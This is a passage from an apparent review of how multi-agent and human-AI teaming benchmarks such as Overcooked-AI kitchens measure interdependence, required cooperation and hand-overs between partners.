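|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI, four open kitchens | Medium | Low | None | Medium | One game | High |
| Overcooked-AI, Forced Coordination | High | Low | None | High | One game | High |
| OvercookedV2 | Medium to high | Low | None | High | One game | Low |
| Hanabi | High | Low | None | High | One game | Low |
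| Yokai | High | Low | None | High | One game | Low |
| The Mind | High | Low | None | High | Ten levels | Low |
| Blocks World for Teams | Medium | Low | None | Medium | One game | Medium |
| ASIST Saturn+ (human players) | High | Medium | None | High | Two missions | Medium |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | High | Low | None | High | One conversation | Medium |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | High | Low | High | Low | No further choice | High |
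| Trust game, played once | High | Low | High | Medium | One later move | High |

Several codes are open to dispute. Forced Coordination gets a high code for coordination because the cook with the onions and dishes has to judge what the other cook needs next. If the only choice were to help or idle, it would be equivalent to the task that needs both cooks, which has a joint share of one third. OvercookedV2 is a set of kitchens, so its mutual dependence varies with the layout.

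Yokai's code for coordination is based more on scores than on rules. Chirra and colleagues reproduce results in which a standard training method averages 7.5 points in self-play but 1.6 when programs from separate training runs play together. By the identity above, average joint control is about 5.9 points.

In Saturn+, the Medic has more influence than the other two players because stabilising victims is the Medic's job. The high code for mutual dependence is right only if critical victims account for a good part of the available points. More importantly, the row describes only the people. Each team had at most one AI adviser, from a pool of up to six agents, and an adviser cannot touch a victim. Its success depends entirely on the players, who are free to ignore it. A row for the adviser and the team would show high power on the players' side, so the dependence among the three people is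 not evidence of dependence between people and AI.

τ²-Bench assumes no conflict between the customer and the agent, and the simulated customer has no separate payoff. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes a check on whether the final database state matches the result expected from the customer's intent. Real customers sometimes want a refund that company policy forbids, which would put their interests in conflict with the agent's instructions.

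The formulas use a table of payoffs that omits the order of moves, which is a weakness when they are applied to the trust game. The first player must act without any guarantee, while the second decides after seeing the first player's move. With the payoffs above, dependence is 0.95 for the first player and 0.91 for the second, and correspondence is −0.46. The near-equal dependence scores suggest equal power because the index does not account for this difference in position.

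### What the environments leave untested

The clearest gap is in the conflict column. All nine environments with an extended task exclude conflict, and the two that include it consist of one or two choices. None of the eleven environments tests an agent on a long joint task with a partner whose interests differ from its own.

The gap matters because a rule that works when interests agree can do badly when they conflict. Wagner and Arkin tested nine simple rules for choosing an action on 1,000 random outcome matrices from each of three regions of their map. The robot's simulated partner always chose the option with its own highest payoff. Where dependence was high and interests agreed, choosing the best joint outcome earned the robot 16.03 points on average, more than any other rule. Where dependence was high and interests conflicted, the same rule earned 13.40, compared with 14.27 for simple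 self-interest and 14.79 for choosing the option with the best guaranteed outcome. A test with only shared scores would therefore have favoured a rule that earned less than self-interest when interests conflicted. However, most differences between the rules were modest, and the matrices were random rather than typical of any real task.

Unequal power among the players is also rare. Most of the environments give the two sides similar influence or let them trade roles. Future interdependence rarely extends beyond one game, so these environments can rarely test whether an agent treats a partner differently when the two will meet again.

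Experiments with people fill some of these gaps. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments from 53 papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They found that power was often unequal, nearly always in the same direction. People managed others in 20 of the studies and AI systems did so in 2, while AI systems gave advice in 32 and people did so in 4. In the largest of their five clusters, with 18 studies, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli note that the person could technically do the whole task alone, and they question whether such a system is more than a tool.

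They found no negotiation, which they define as parties in conflict trying to reach agreement. People and AI systems did not deliberately hold opposing views in any of the experiments. The lack of conflict is therefore not limited to benchmarks for training agents.

Hughes and Habli's review used Thompson's three forms of interdependence plus a fourth, intensive interdependence, in which all team members work together as a unit. Their table lists 22 sequential teams, 14 reciprocal, 18 intensive and no pooled. But Hughes assigned these codes from the papers' accounts of each team, not from records of what the partners did, so the review is less informative about parallel play than it first appears.

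In one of the reciprocal teams, a person and an AI system had eight minutes to collect as many crates as they could, in numerical order, in the combat simulation *Arma III*. Hughes and Habli classify the two as having the same role, meaning that each could perform every part of the task. The numbering gave them a reason to keep track of each other, but it does not show that they did. Because the classification describes how the task is organised, it cannot rule out parallel play.

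The scheme classifies workflow separately from outcomes, which can lead to surprising placements. It puts a Hanabi study among the sequential teams, because the players take turns, and two Overcooked studies among the reciprocal ones. But turn order is a poor indicator of how much a good move depends on the other player. In Hanabi, the value of a hint depends on how the partner will interpret it, which is a demanding kind of joint control.

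Earlier research on military teams had already separated the two. Asiala and colleagues describe two questionnaires that Arthur and colleagues published in 2005. One measures how work flows between team members, and the other measures how much doing a task as well as possible requires working with others. Both gave consistent ratings, with reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but they correlated only moderately.

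Asiala and colleagues' review, conducted to choose a testbed for their own research programme, illustrates how practical concerns can outweigh interdependence. They describe interdependence as probably the most important dimension of a testbed, but a requirement for significant coordination or interdependence came 22nd in their internal ranking of 23 desirable features. Conflict between individual and team goals came fourth, although it had not emerged from their surveys of researchers and military experts.

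Interdependence and conflict did not receive separate scores. Both fell under a general category for task features, which could contribute at most 20 of the 150 points. The scoring guide for that category covers information processing and adjustable difficulty but does not mention interdependence or conflict. Cost and speed of implementation could contribute 30 points, as could data collection.

The ranking reflects these priorities. It is useful for someone who has to build a laboratory on a budget, but it does not measure how much the partners need each other. Blocks World for Teams scored 85 and 78 from the two evaluators, while the Overcooked-AI kitchens scored 59 from each. Yet Asiala and colleagues describe cooperation in Blocks World as "opportunistic rather than strictly required", and one of the Overcooked-AI kitchens cannot produce a soup without both cooks. The researchers later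 dropped *Black Horizon*, a spacecraft game that had scored 75 and 85, because its players compete as individuals. That was reasonable for a programme on teamwork, but it removed the only shortlisted game with openly opposed interests.

### What a small table omits from a long game

Each of the kitchen tasks above compares two options per cook. In a standard episode of Overcooked-AI, a cook chooses among six actions at each of 400 steps, which allows about 10³¹¹ possible sequences. A two-by-two table has to represent all of these with two options per cook, and the analyst's choice of options can decide the result. For example, two tables can both describe Counter Circuit correctly but give different results. One that compares making soup alone with idling resembles the table for parallel soups, with no joint control. One that compares passing onions with working alone resembles the table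 for the passing task, where joint control accounts for 82 per cent.

Fixed options also leave out adaptation. A table whose only rows are "pass" and "work alone" cannot represent a cook who begins alone and starts passing only once the partner joins in. An analyst can add a row for this adaptive cook, but the table will then show only the average value of adapting, not when the cook adapted or what prompted it.

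The average over an episode can hide moments of strong dependence. Carroll and colleagues describe one in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. A soup is ready near the human player, who is also close to the dishes, while the AI agent faces a second pot that still needs an onion. The layout makes it best for the human to fill the second pot and the agent to deliver the finished soup, but the human seems about to fetch a dish. If the agent assumes the human will turn back for an onion and goes for a dish as well, nobody fills the pot. For those few seconds, the right action depends almost entirely on what the other player does. Over 400 steps, a few such moments may barely change the total score of two capable cooks who otherwise work separately.

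The payoff table also leaves out what each player knows. In The Mind, the payoffs for playing or holding a card would be the same if both players could see all the cards, but the game would then be trivial. It is difficult because each player has to infer the partner's lowest card from how long the partner waits.

Even when the options are well chosen, the measure of joint control depends on the exact values in the cells. Wagner and Arkin observe that the order of the outcomes is often more important than their exact values, but this applies to choosing an action, not to measuring joint control. In the passing task, for example, if a cook whose partner doesn't cooperate brought the pair to 30 points instead of 20, the order of the results would stay the same, but joint control's share would fall from 82 to 67 per cent.

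Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that their method is limited by its need for a complete matrix. For a simulated game, researchers can estimate the cells by choosing two policies for each role and playing all four pairings many times. They can then calculate the three effects from the average scores. Repeating this with several pairs of policies would show how much the results depend on the choice of policies. One of the policies should be an idle partner, because comparing it with a working partner shows whether the task needs both partners.

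## Tasks that one partner cannot complete alone

Researchers in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, have an exact definition of a task that needs more than one partner. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) call this need "required cooperation" in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*.

### Required cooperation as a planning problem

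In one account of planning, a problem consists of variables that describe the world, a set of agents with the actions open to each, a starting state and a goal. The problem requires cooperation if the agents can reach the goal together but none can reach it alone. Every successful plan then includes actions by at least two agents.

Serving a soup meets this definition in Forced Coordination but not in Counter Circuit. Passing onions over the counter saves time in Counter Circuit, but Zhang and Kambhampati treat cooperation that only saves time as efficient, not necessary.

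Zhang and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a fast method that works in general. The proof starts with a planning problem in which one agent must reach a goal. It then adds a second agent with a single action that achieves the goal but can be taken only after the first agent has taken a step available from the start. The two agents can always succeed together, and the second cannot succeed alone, so cooperation is required exactly when the first agent cannot reach the goal by itself. A general method for detecting required cooperation would therefore also solve every one-agent planning problem, and those are already known to be PSPACE-complete.

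Because a direct answer is hard to compute, Zhang and Kambhampati look for conditions that are quick to check and can make cooperation necessary.

| Agents | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different | They can reach different places or states | Each truck has to stay in its own city, and there are packages to move within both cities |
| Different | They have different attributes | One rover has a camera, another can analyse rocks, and the mission needs both |
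| Different | They can take different actions | A truck cannot fly and a plane lands only at airports, so a package for an address in another city needs both |
| Identical | Some moves cannot be undone | Two packages must go from A to B and from A to C along one-way roads, and a truck that has reached B cannot come back |
| Identical | Actions depend on one another in a loop | Two thieves want to move a diamond to another room |

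In the last example, both thieves start in the room with the diamond. Taking the diamond locks the door, and the switch that unlocks the door is in the other room. A lone thief who takes the diamond is trapped, and one who goes to the switch first has to leave the diamond behind. Two thieves succeed if one waits by the switch while the other takes the diamond.

If a task requires several agents only because their abilities differ, a "super agent" with all those abilities could do it alone. For example, a truck that could fly would not need a plane. But merging two identical trucks adds no new abilities, so the one-way roads would still prevent the merged truck from finishing the job. In Forced Coordination, the two cooks have the same skills but can each reach only one side of the counter, like the trucks confined to their cities. A cook who could reach both sides would not need a partner.

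Zhang and Kambhampati also prove that if a problem has a solution and none of these conditions holds, any one of the agents can solve it alone. But one agent can sometimes solve a problem alone even when a condition does hold. For example, a truck and a plane have different abilities, but the truck can deliver a package across town without the plane. In a benchmark, two partners with different roles therefore need each other only if the goal requires both roles.

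### Required and opportunistic dependence

A yes-or-no definition leaves out help that a partner could do without. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), who design robots to work with people, include such help in *Coactive Design* by distinguishing required or "hard" dependence, where someone cannot do an activity alone, from opportunistic or "soft" dependence, where working jointly would be faster or more reliable. Warnings, progress reports and offers to run an errand on the way are examples of the soft kind. Their impression is that managing soft dependence well often separates great teams from good ones, but they did not measure this.

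Their interdependence analysis table applies the distinction to each part of a task. The rows list the subtasks and the capacities each one requires. The columns list the possible ways to divide the work, with one team member performing the subtask and the others supporting. The analyst then colours each cell.

| Colour | In the performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
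| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues used the table in a virtual disaster-response competition, where an operator controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose. The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator had to. Either could position the hand, but neither was fully reliable, so each could help the other. Because of the delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance while it walked. A single label for the whole task would not have shown these differences.

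The operator's optional help mattered. Johnson and colleagues first tried to automate the grasp with a recorded script that gave the operator no chance to check it, and the attempts kept failing. They then let the operator pause, correct, repeat or skip steps. The team used about 50 scripts over five competition runs. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight failures.

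The same analysis distinguishes two Overcooked-AI kitchens by the subtask of bringing an onion to the pot. In Counter Circuit, the performer is green because it can do this alone, and the supporter is green because it can save the performer the walk. In Forced Coordination, the cook beside the pot is red because it cannot fetch an onion. A benchmark made up only of kitchens like Forced Coordination would test whether agents can cooperate when they must, but not whether they notice an opportunity to help.

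### Running each partner alone

An experimenter can test whether a task requires cooperation by running each partner alone. One successful solo run proves that it does not, but failed runs are weaker evidence because a better player might have succeeded. The PSPACE result implies that ruling out every solo solution can be computationally hard. In a small kitchen, though, an experimenter can usually tell from the floor plan whether one partner could complete the task alone.

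The solo scores also give a simple measure of what the partners gain by working as a team:

Gain from teamwork = (team score − sum of solo scores) / team score

| First partner alone | Second partner alone | Team | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80 | (80 − 80)/80 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | (100 − 0)/100 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 120 | (120 − 80)/120 | 1/3 |

Each soup is worth 20 points. In the first row, each cook serves two soups alone and the pair serves four together, the same total they would reach by working in parallel. In the second row, neither cook serves any soup alone. In the third row, the team serves six soups, two more than the cooks would serve separately, so a third of the score comes from working together. The gain is at most 1 if scores cannot fall below zero. It is negative when partners get in each other's way and undefined when the team scores zero.

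The formula is closely related to joint control. Suppose each partner can either work or idle, and the pair scores nothing if both idle. Joint control is then half the difference between the team score and the sum of the solo scores, so the gain is twice the joint control divided by the team score. The gain keeps the sign of joint control, which is lost when joint control is squared to compute its share. The task that needs both cooks has a gain of 1, and the single order that either cook could fill has a gain of −1, although joint control's share is 33 per cent in both.

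The gain alone does not show how much each partner depends on the other. If the first partner scores 60 alone, the second scores 0 alone and the team scores 100, the gain is 0.4. But the second partner depends completely on the first, while the first could earn most of the points without help. An evaluation should therefore report both solo scores with the gain.

A benchmark report should also identify the player that produced the solo scores. An agent that has always received onions from a partner may wait at the counter when it is alone. Its solo score in Counter Circuit would then be zero and the gain would be 1, even though one cook can make soup in that kitchen. That result would correctly describe how much this agent relies on its partner. To find out what the task requires, the experimenter needs the best solo score that any player can reach, for example from an agent trained to work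 alone.

### Where the gain misleads

A solo run can remove the partner from the game or keep it there but inactive, and the two can give different scores. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test games, includes a run with an inactive partner in its version of Counter Circuit. The partner never moves, and the tested agent has to realise that no help is coming and do everything itself. The score therefore depends partly on how soon the agent stops waiting. An inactive partner also takes up floor space. In Cramped Room or Coordination Ring, a partner standing in a bad spot can lower the solo score and make the gain from cooperation look larger than it is.

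Shared equipment has the opposite effect. Cramped Room has one pot, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes good play there as keeping that pot in continuous use. Suppose one cook alone serves five soups, worth 100 points, and two cooks together serve seven, worth 140. The second cook added 40 points, but the gain is (140 − 200)/140, or about −0.43, because the sum of the solo scores assumes two pots and the team has only one. A fairer comparison would put two agents trained to work alone in the same kitchen, where they would have to compete for the pot and floor space as the team does.

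Time limits can distort the result even more. For example, an order for two soups might earn 40 points only if both arrive within 50 seconds. Each cook has a pot and needs 40 seconds to make one soup. Neither cook can fill the order alone, but two cooks who make one soup each and ignore each other will fill it in time. The gain is 1, even though this is parallel play. If the limit rises to 80 seconds, either cook can fill the order alone, and the gain drops to −1.

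Whether the shorter time limit creates a real need for a partner depends partly on how need is defined. Johnson and colleagues count time as part of a performer's capacity. In their example, a robot that can fetch a soda, but not within 30 seconds, lacks the capacity to meet that limit. Zhang and Kambhampati leave time out of their model and remark that adding it can only make required cooperation more common. On either view, a task can require two partners without requiring them to use each other's work. Repeating the solo runs with a longer limit would show whether the partner supplied something the other lacked or only made the work faster.

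A similar problem arises when language-model agents hold different information. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents each see an incomplete map of a maze and must agree on every move before it takes effect. For a fair comparison with solo play, one agent can receive both partial maps. This agent is a super agent in Zhang and Kambhampati's sense, and the comparison measures what is lost when two agents have to share the information through conversation. Testing whether either agent needs the other would require a solo run with only one of the maps. *MAC-Bench* (2026) gives a single agent and four multi-agent systems the same instructions and tools for 48 business and software tasks. This comparison shows whether a team does better than one well-equipped agent, but not whether the team's members depend on one another.

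With more than two partners, solo runs can't show whether every partner is needed. *AgentWorld* (2026) states that no single agent can complete its tasks, which are for teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment. A task for 20 agents could meet that condition even if three of them were enough to complete it. Zhang and Kambhampati define the minimum number of agents that can solve a problem, but computing it is as hard as determining whether the problem requires cooperation. Leaving out one agent at a time is a practical substitute, although it misses cases where two agents can each replace the other.

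### Kitchens that force a hand-over

Several designers have avoided these measurement problems by building kitchens where a lone cook cannot deliver anything. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Collab-Overcooked* because earlier benchmarks for language-model agents let one agent finish supposedly collaborative tasks alone. They found that only one of the seven benchmarks they reviewed forced collaboration, and only in part.

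In Collab-Overcooked, two cooks, Alice and Bob, share only a counter. Alice has the ingredients, dishes, a chopping board and a blender, while Bob has the pot, the oven and the delivery point. Only one of them knows the recipe, so they also have to talk. To make baked pumpkin soup, Alice fetches and slices a pumpkin, then passes Bob the slices and a dish. Bob bakes the slices, boils them, fills the dish and delivers it. The benchmark has 30 such tasks at six levels, requiring 2 to 17 collaborative actions. Each pair has one and a half times the shortest possible time to finish.

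The models of that period could manage only the shorter tasks. Pairs run by GPT-4o completed 94 per cent of the easiest tasks and 4 per cent of the hardest, while five pairs of human volunteers were nearly perfect at every level. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues tested the models on five collaborative actions from the same recipe. The models did well on the first action and worse on the later ones, but most of the decline disappeared when the researchers rewrote the recipe so that a later action came first. This suggests that the models struggled mainly because they lost track of their place in the recipe, which would also hurt a cook working alone, and not because they could not cooperate.

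Low scores are generally hard to interpret in forced designs. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that the weaker agent limits the score in Forced Coordination, because each agent has a separate job. A high score in such a kitchen is good evidence that both partners contributed, but a low score may mean either that they coordinated badly or that one of them was bad at its own job.

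*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train agents for partners who adapt to them. It uses a kitchen where a divider separates two cooks and every salad needs one ingredient from each side. Each cook chops an ingredient and puts it on a shared plate in the middle, and only the cook on the right can deliver the dish. The pair can choose among three salads but cannot discuss the choice.

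The solo score here should be the number of deliveries, not reward points. A finished dish earns 10 points, but agents also receive half a point for handling an object for the first time and one point for moving a recipe forward. An agent with an idle partner can collect some of these smaller rewards without serving a salad, which would put the gain from teamwork below 1, although it is exactly 1 when measured in deliveries.

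Even so, that figure is a weak measure of how hard the teamwork is. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues also built a larger kitchen with six salads, where each partner can make only two and the agent has to find out which. The language model GPT-6.1, controlling one cook, succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes when its adaptive partners could make every salad, but in 33 per cent when they could make only two. Kitchen size does not explain the drop, because the model succeeded every time in both kitchens with simple partners that stuck to one recipe. With the limited partners, its success rose from 16 per cent in the first episode to 46 per cent in the fifth, so it was slowly learning what they could do. An agent trained with the NestRL method succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes with such partners.

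In the three-salad kitchen, 25 people also played with the NestRL agent and with an agent trained by a rival method, PACE. The pairs delivered the salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes with the NestRL agent and 52.0 per cent with the PACE agent. Every delivery needed an ingredient from each side of the kitchen, so the person and the agent must both have contributed. In Counter Circuit, a similar difference could have arisen because one agent was better at cooking alone.

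The NestRL study includes a second forced task, in which two agents on a grid can collect a fruit only if both stand next to it and pick it up in the same time step. The agents have identical abilities and can go anywhere, so cooperation is necessary only because of the timing, which Zhang and Kambhampati's model leaves out.

In *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), one vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, controls both cooks. The model chooses each cook's next action in a separate call, which includes a picture of the kitchen and a note of what the other cook is doing. In 3 of the 20 kitchens, the cooks work in separate areas and neither can finish a dish alone, so they have to hand items over.

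The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35 per cent of all orders and 58 per cent (seven of twelve) in the separated kitchens. A scripted program that knew the location of every station completed 21 per cent overall but only one of the twelve, probably because its rules gave passing food across the counter the lowest priority. These figures are rough because they come from one run per kitchen, but they show that a forced hand-over need not be an obstacle when the same model plays both partners.

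The separated kitchens require cooperation under Zhang and Kambhampati's definition, which counts agents by the actions available to them, regardless of whether one planner or two control them. An idle-partner run would also show this, since stopping either cook would reduce deliveries to zero. Neither test can detect that the same model controls both cooks and so never has to predict what a partner with different habits will do. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not test inference about an independently controlled partner. They could test this in the same kitchens by having a different model or a person control the second cook.

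## Counting how partners' actions enable each other

A solo run shows whether a task needs two partners, but not what two partners did together. To study that, researchers need a record of the game and a rule for deciding which actions depended on each other. Biswas and colleagues (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) wrote a program that applies such a rule to every move. It counts constructive interdependence, their term for cases where one partner's action enables the other's and helps reach the goal.

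### Following one onion

The program borrows its notation from automated planning. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Picking up an onion from a counter, for example, has the precondition that an onion is there. Two actions by different partners form an interdependent pair when the earlier one makes a precondition of the later one true. The partner who acts first is the giver and the other is the receiver.

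An onion in Counter Circuit might pass through these steps:

1. The first cook takes an onion from the dispenser. This enables nothing for the second cook, who cannot take it out of the first cook's hands.
2. The first cook puts the onion on the central counter. The program adds "onion on counter" to a list of facts that the first cook has brought about.
3. The second cook picks the onion up. The precondition matches an entry on the first cook's list, so the first cook is the giver and the second is the receiver.
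4. The second cook puts the onion in a pot and later serves the soup.

The program then checks two conditions. The hand-over must be goal-reaching, meaning that the onion ended up in a soup that somebody served. It must also be non-looping, meaning that the giver does not get the onion back in the same state and the receiver has not held it in that state before. This onion passes both checks, so it adds one to the count. An onion still in the pot when the game ends adds nothing, and neither does one the cooks pass back and forth.

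These conditions can change which agents look cooperative. An earlier version of the paper counted interdependent actions without them, and a pair of HSP agents had a larger share of such actions in Counter Circuit than a pair of COLE agents (33 per cent against 23). In the published version, HSP's count in self-play is far below COLE's. The test games may also have differed, but HSP's earlier lead could have come largely from passes that led to nothing useful.

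The non-looping condition sometimes excludes useful help. Biswas and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue game where a nurse hands a medical kit to a police officer to free a hand, then takes it back later and uses it on a victim. The condition excludes this exchange because the kit returns to its earlier state. Biswas and colleagues suggest recording that the kit was "passed temporarily", so that its state is no longer the same. This works, but whoever writes the list of facts then also decides what counts as cooperation.

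The count can also miss help that makes a partner's action easier but isn't strictly necessary for it. In the rescue game, a nurse treats a victim in 20 time steps, or in 100 if the room is on fire. A firefighter who puts out the fire therefore speeds up a treatment that was already possible. To count this help, Biswas and colleagues treat the absence of fire as a precondition for fast treatment. In a kitchen, a cook's stepping aside to let the other pass isn't counted unless somebody writes a similar rule.

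### What happened with human partners

Biswas and colleagues tested agents from four training methods in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where it is required. All four methods create a varied set of practice partners and then train an agent to play with them. FCP takes its partners from ordinary self-play. MEP adds a reward for varied behaviour, HSP gives the partners hidden preferences for certain kitchen tasks, and COLE takes into account which partners cooperate badly with each other. The agents played with scripted programs, copies of themselves, learned models of human play, and people.

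The participants came from the researchers' university, and almost two-thirds did not know the game. After a practice round with a scripted partner, each person played 16 rounds, each with a different trained agent. Under the instructions, they had 60 seconds to serve a soup. After every round, they rated how well they and the agent had worked together.

When agents played with people, the team's reward and its constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination and at 0.19 in Counter Circuit. In Counter Circuit, the agents ignored 70 to 98 per cent of people's attempts to hand something over. Biswas and colleagues conclude that agents with high rewards often fail to bring about cooperation, and that reward alone cannot measure it.

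The participants had a somewhat better impression of their partners. In Counter Circuit, they gave an average rating of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 to the statement that it had tried to work with them. Both averages are significantly above the neutral score of 3, though the test treated the 169 ratings as independent when each person had given several. Biswas and colleagues take the gap between ratings and behaviour as a reason not to rely on questionnaires. But the participants may have had a broader idea of teamwork. An agent that keeps out of the way and serves its own soups could reasonably seem helpful to someone who has only a minute to serve one.

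The paper gives the number of participants as both 36 and 31, probably because 5 of the 36 recruits took part only in a pilot. It also gives one agent's result as both 0.83 and 1.83. These inconsistencies matter more for comparing individual agents than for the overall finding that counts were low.

### Why reward and hand-overs agree in Forced Coordination

The correlation of 0.81 is largely arithmetic. The cook who has the onions and dishes in Forced Coordination must pass three onions and a dish for every soup. If a pair serves *n* soups, it earns 20*n* points and needs 4*n* hand-overs:

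Constructive interdependence = 4*n* = reward / 5

Onions that never reach a served soup do not count, so even a pair that puts half its onions on the wrong counter should have four hand-overs per soup. The best teams in the study had 3.94 to 4.00 per 20 points. Some other teams had fewer than four, which should be impossible in this kitchen and suggests that the program missed some hand-overs. If the program counted every hand-over, the correlation would be 1 however well or badly the teams worked together.

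The high correlation therefore shows that the program mostly works, but it is not independent evidence that constructive interdependence measures good cooperation. In Counter Circuit, a served soup can involve anything from no hand-overs to several, so the correlation there could take any value. It is 0.19, which means that differences in hand-overs account for about 4 per cent of the variation in reward. This supports the narrower claim that a Counter Circuit score is a poor measure of how much the cooks relied on each other.

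### When working alone is a sound choice

A low count in Counter Circuit is a failure only if passing onions would have been better, and the published results do not always suggest that it would. The COLE and HSP pairs both earned 120 points in self-play despite very different counts, so COLE's additional hand-overs produced no more soup. In the earlier version of the paper, teams had to serve three soups as fast as possible. HSP and a learned model of human play finished in 814 steps, with 18 per cent of the HSP team's actions interdependent. COLE and the same model took 850 steps, even though 28 per cent of the COLE team's actions were interdependent.

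Passing is also a gamble on the partner. The human model took up 41 per cent of the hand-overs that COLE offered and 17 per cent of those that HSP offered. Suppose an onion that the partner collects saves the team *s* steps and one that the partner ignores wastes *c* steps. If the partner collects a share *p* of the onions, offering them pays on average only when:

*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The saving has to be about 1.4 times the loss at 41 per cent, and about five times the loss at 17 per cent. An agent that expects a partner like this may do better carrying its own onions.

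Parallel play may be the best response to an unreliable partner even when two cooks could score higher by working together. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, a perfect score in Counter Circuit requires passing onions over the middle counter.

Biswas and colleagues make a stronger case about the ignored attempts. They argue that an agent that ignores a person's offers misses chances to help the team and may seem uncooperative. The giver takes the risk described above, spending time without knowing whether anyone will collect the onion, but the receiver takes no such risk because the onion is already on the counter and using it saves a walk to the dispenser. An agent that repeatedly walks past the onion has failed to adapt, unless its hands are full or the pots have no room.

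An experiment with HSP shows how much this failure can lower scores. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) paired agents in Counter Circuit with a script that puts onions on the middle counter. The HSP agent scored 147 to 149 points with this partner, depending on its starting position, while agents from three other methods, including MEP, scored between 72 and 112. HSP and MEP had scored about the same with a learned model of human play, so HSP's lead of more than 35 points over MEP probably came from making better use of the onions rather than from greater general skill.

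Yu and colleagues also found that HSP passed onions with people more often than the other agents did, which is hard to reconcile with its low counts in Biswas and colleagues' study. Participants had different chances to learn in the two studies. Yu and colleagues let them explore the agents without a time limit and then play six scored games with each. They also slowed the agents to roughly human speed, because people had complained that they could contribute little when their partner was much faster. In Biswas and colleagues' study, participants met a different agent every round. A low count may therefore reflect the test conditions as much as the agent's training.

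The figure of 70 to 98 per cent may also overstate how often agents ignored people. The program counts an action as an offer if it could enable something the partner might do, whatever the person intended, so someone who puts down an onion to fetch a dish has made an offer. In the earlier tests, Biswas and colleagues noticed that the human model often put soup on a counter and then picked it up itself. The agents ignored 70 to 85 per cent of the model's offers in those tests, and the model ignored 59 to 83 per cent of theirs. A scripted partner that only puts out onions gives a cleaner test, because every onion it puts down is meant for the other cook.

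### Rewarding hand-overs in training

If agents rarely discover hand-overs by themselves, a designer can reward hand-overs during training, as Biswas and colleagues tried in an experiment. A higher count after such training is weak evidence of better cooperation, because the agents were rewarded for the same behaviour the program counts.

Needless hand-overs can also inflate the count. A cook standing at a pot with an onion could put it on the counter and wait for the partner to put it in the pot. Once the soup is served, this hand-over meets both conditions, because the onion was used and never went back, even though it wasted several steps. The non-looping rule stops two cooks from collecting rewards by passing the same onion back and forth, but it does not check whether a hand-over saved any work. Anyone training agents to increase the count would at least have to confirm that the team's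 score rose with it, ideally with partners who had not received the same reward.

Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) anticipated this problem with a different measure in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*. They proposed training agents on how strongly their actions influence each other. They expected that too little weight on coordination would produce agents that succeed at a partner's expense, and that maximising it would probably produce complicated oscillations that ignore the task. They suggested setting a target between the two extremes and varying it experimentally.

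### Measures that need no list of preconditions

Writing out the preconditions and effects of every action is feasible in a kitchen task with a dozen kinds of action. It is harder in a chase across open ground, or in a card game, where a hint may make the right move obvious without making any new move legal. Researchers can instead look for dependence in the data with two statistical methods. Partial information decomposition measures how well the partners' actions predict a result, separately and together. Convergent cross mapping tests whether one partner's movements can be recovered from the other's.

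| Measure | What it takes in | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive interdependence | A log of one game and a list of each action's preconditions and effects | Individual hand-overs that contributed to the goal, with a giver and a receiver | Making way, waiting, and any help not listed as a precondition |
| Information decomposition | Many examples of both partners' actions and the result | Information about the result that only the two actions together provide | Which action helped, and whether the partners worked separately |
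| Convergent cross mapping | Long records of movement | Influence of one partner's movements on the other's | Whether the influence was any use to the team |

### Information in the partners' combined actions

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide the information that two partners' actions, X₁ and X₂, carry about a result, Y:

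I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either action alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. The data give three totals (the information from X₁, from X₂ and from both together), but there are four unknowns because each action has its own unique amount. The analyst therefore has to choose a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the two single-action totals, which makes synergy the joint total minus the larger one.

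Synergy can fail to detect parallel play when the result is a team score. The table applies this definition to the four illustrative kitchen tasks from the comparison of shared-score environments, assuming each cook picks an option by tossing a fair coin.

| Task | Both actions together | Each action alone | Synergy | Joint control's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel soups | 1.50 bits | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bit | 0% |
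| Both cooks needed | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits | 33% |
| Passing | 1.50 bits | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bit | 82% |
| Matching | 1.00 bit | 0 bits | 1.00 bit | 100% |

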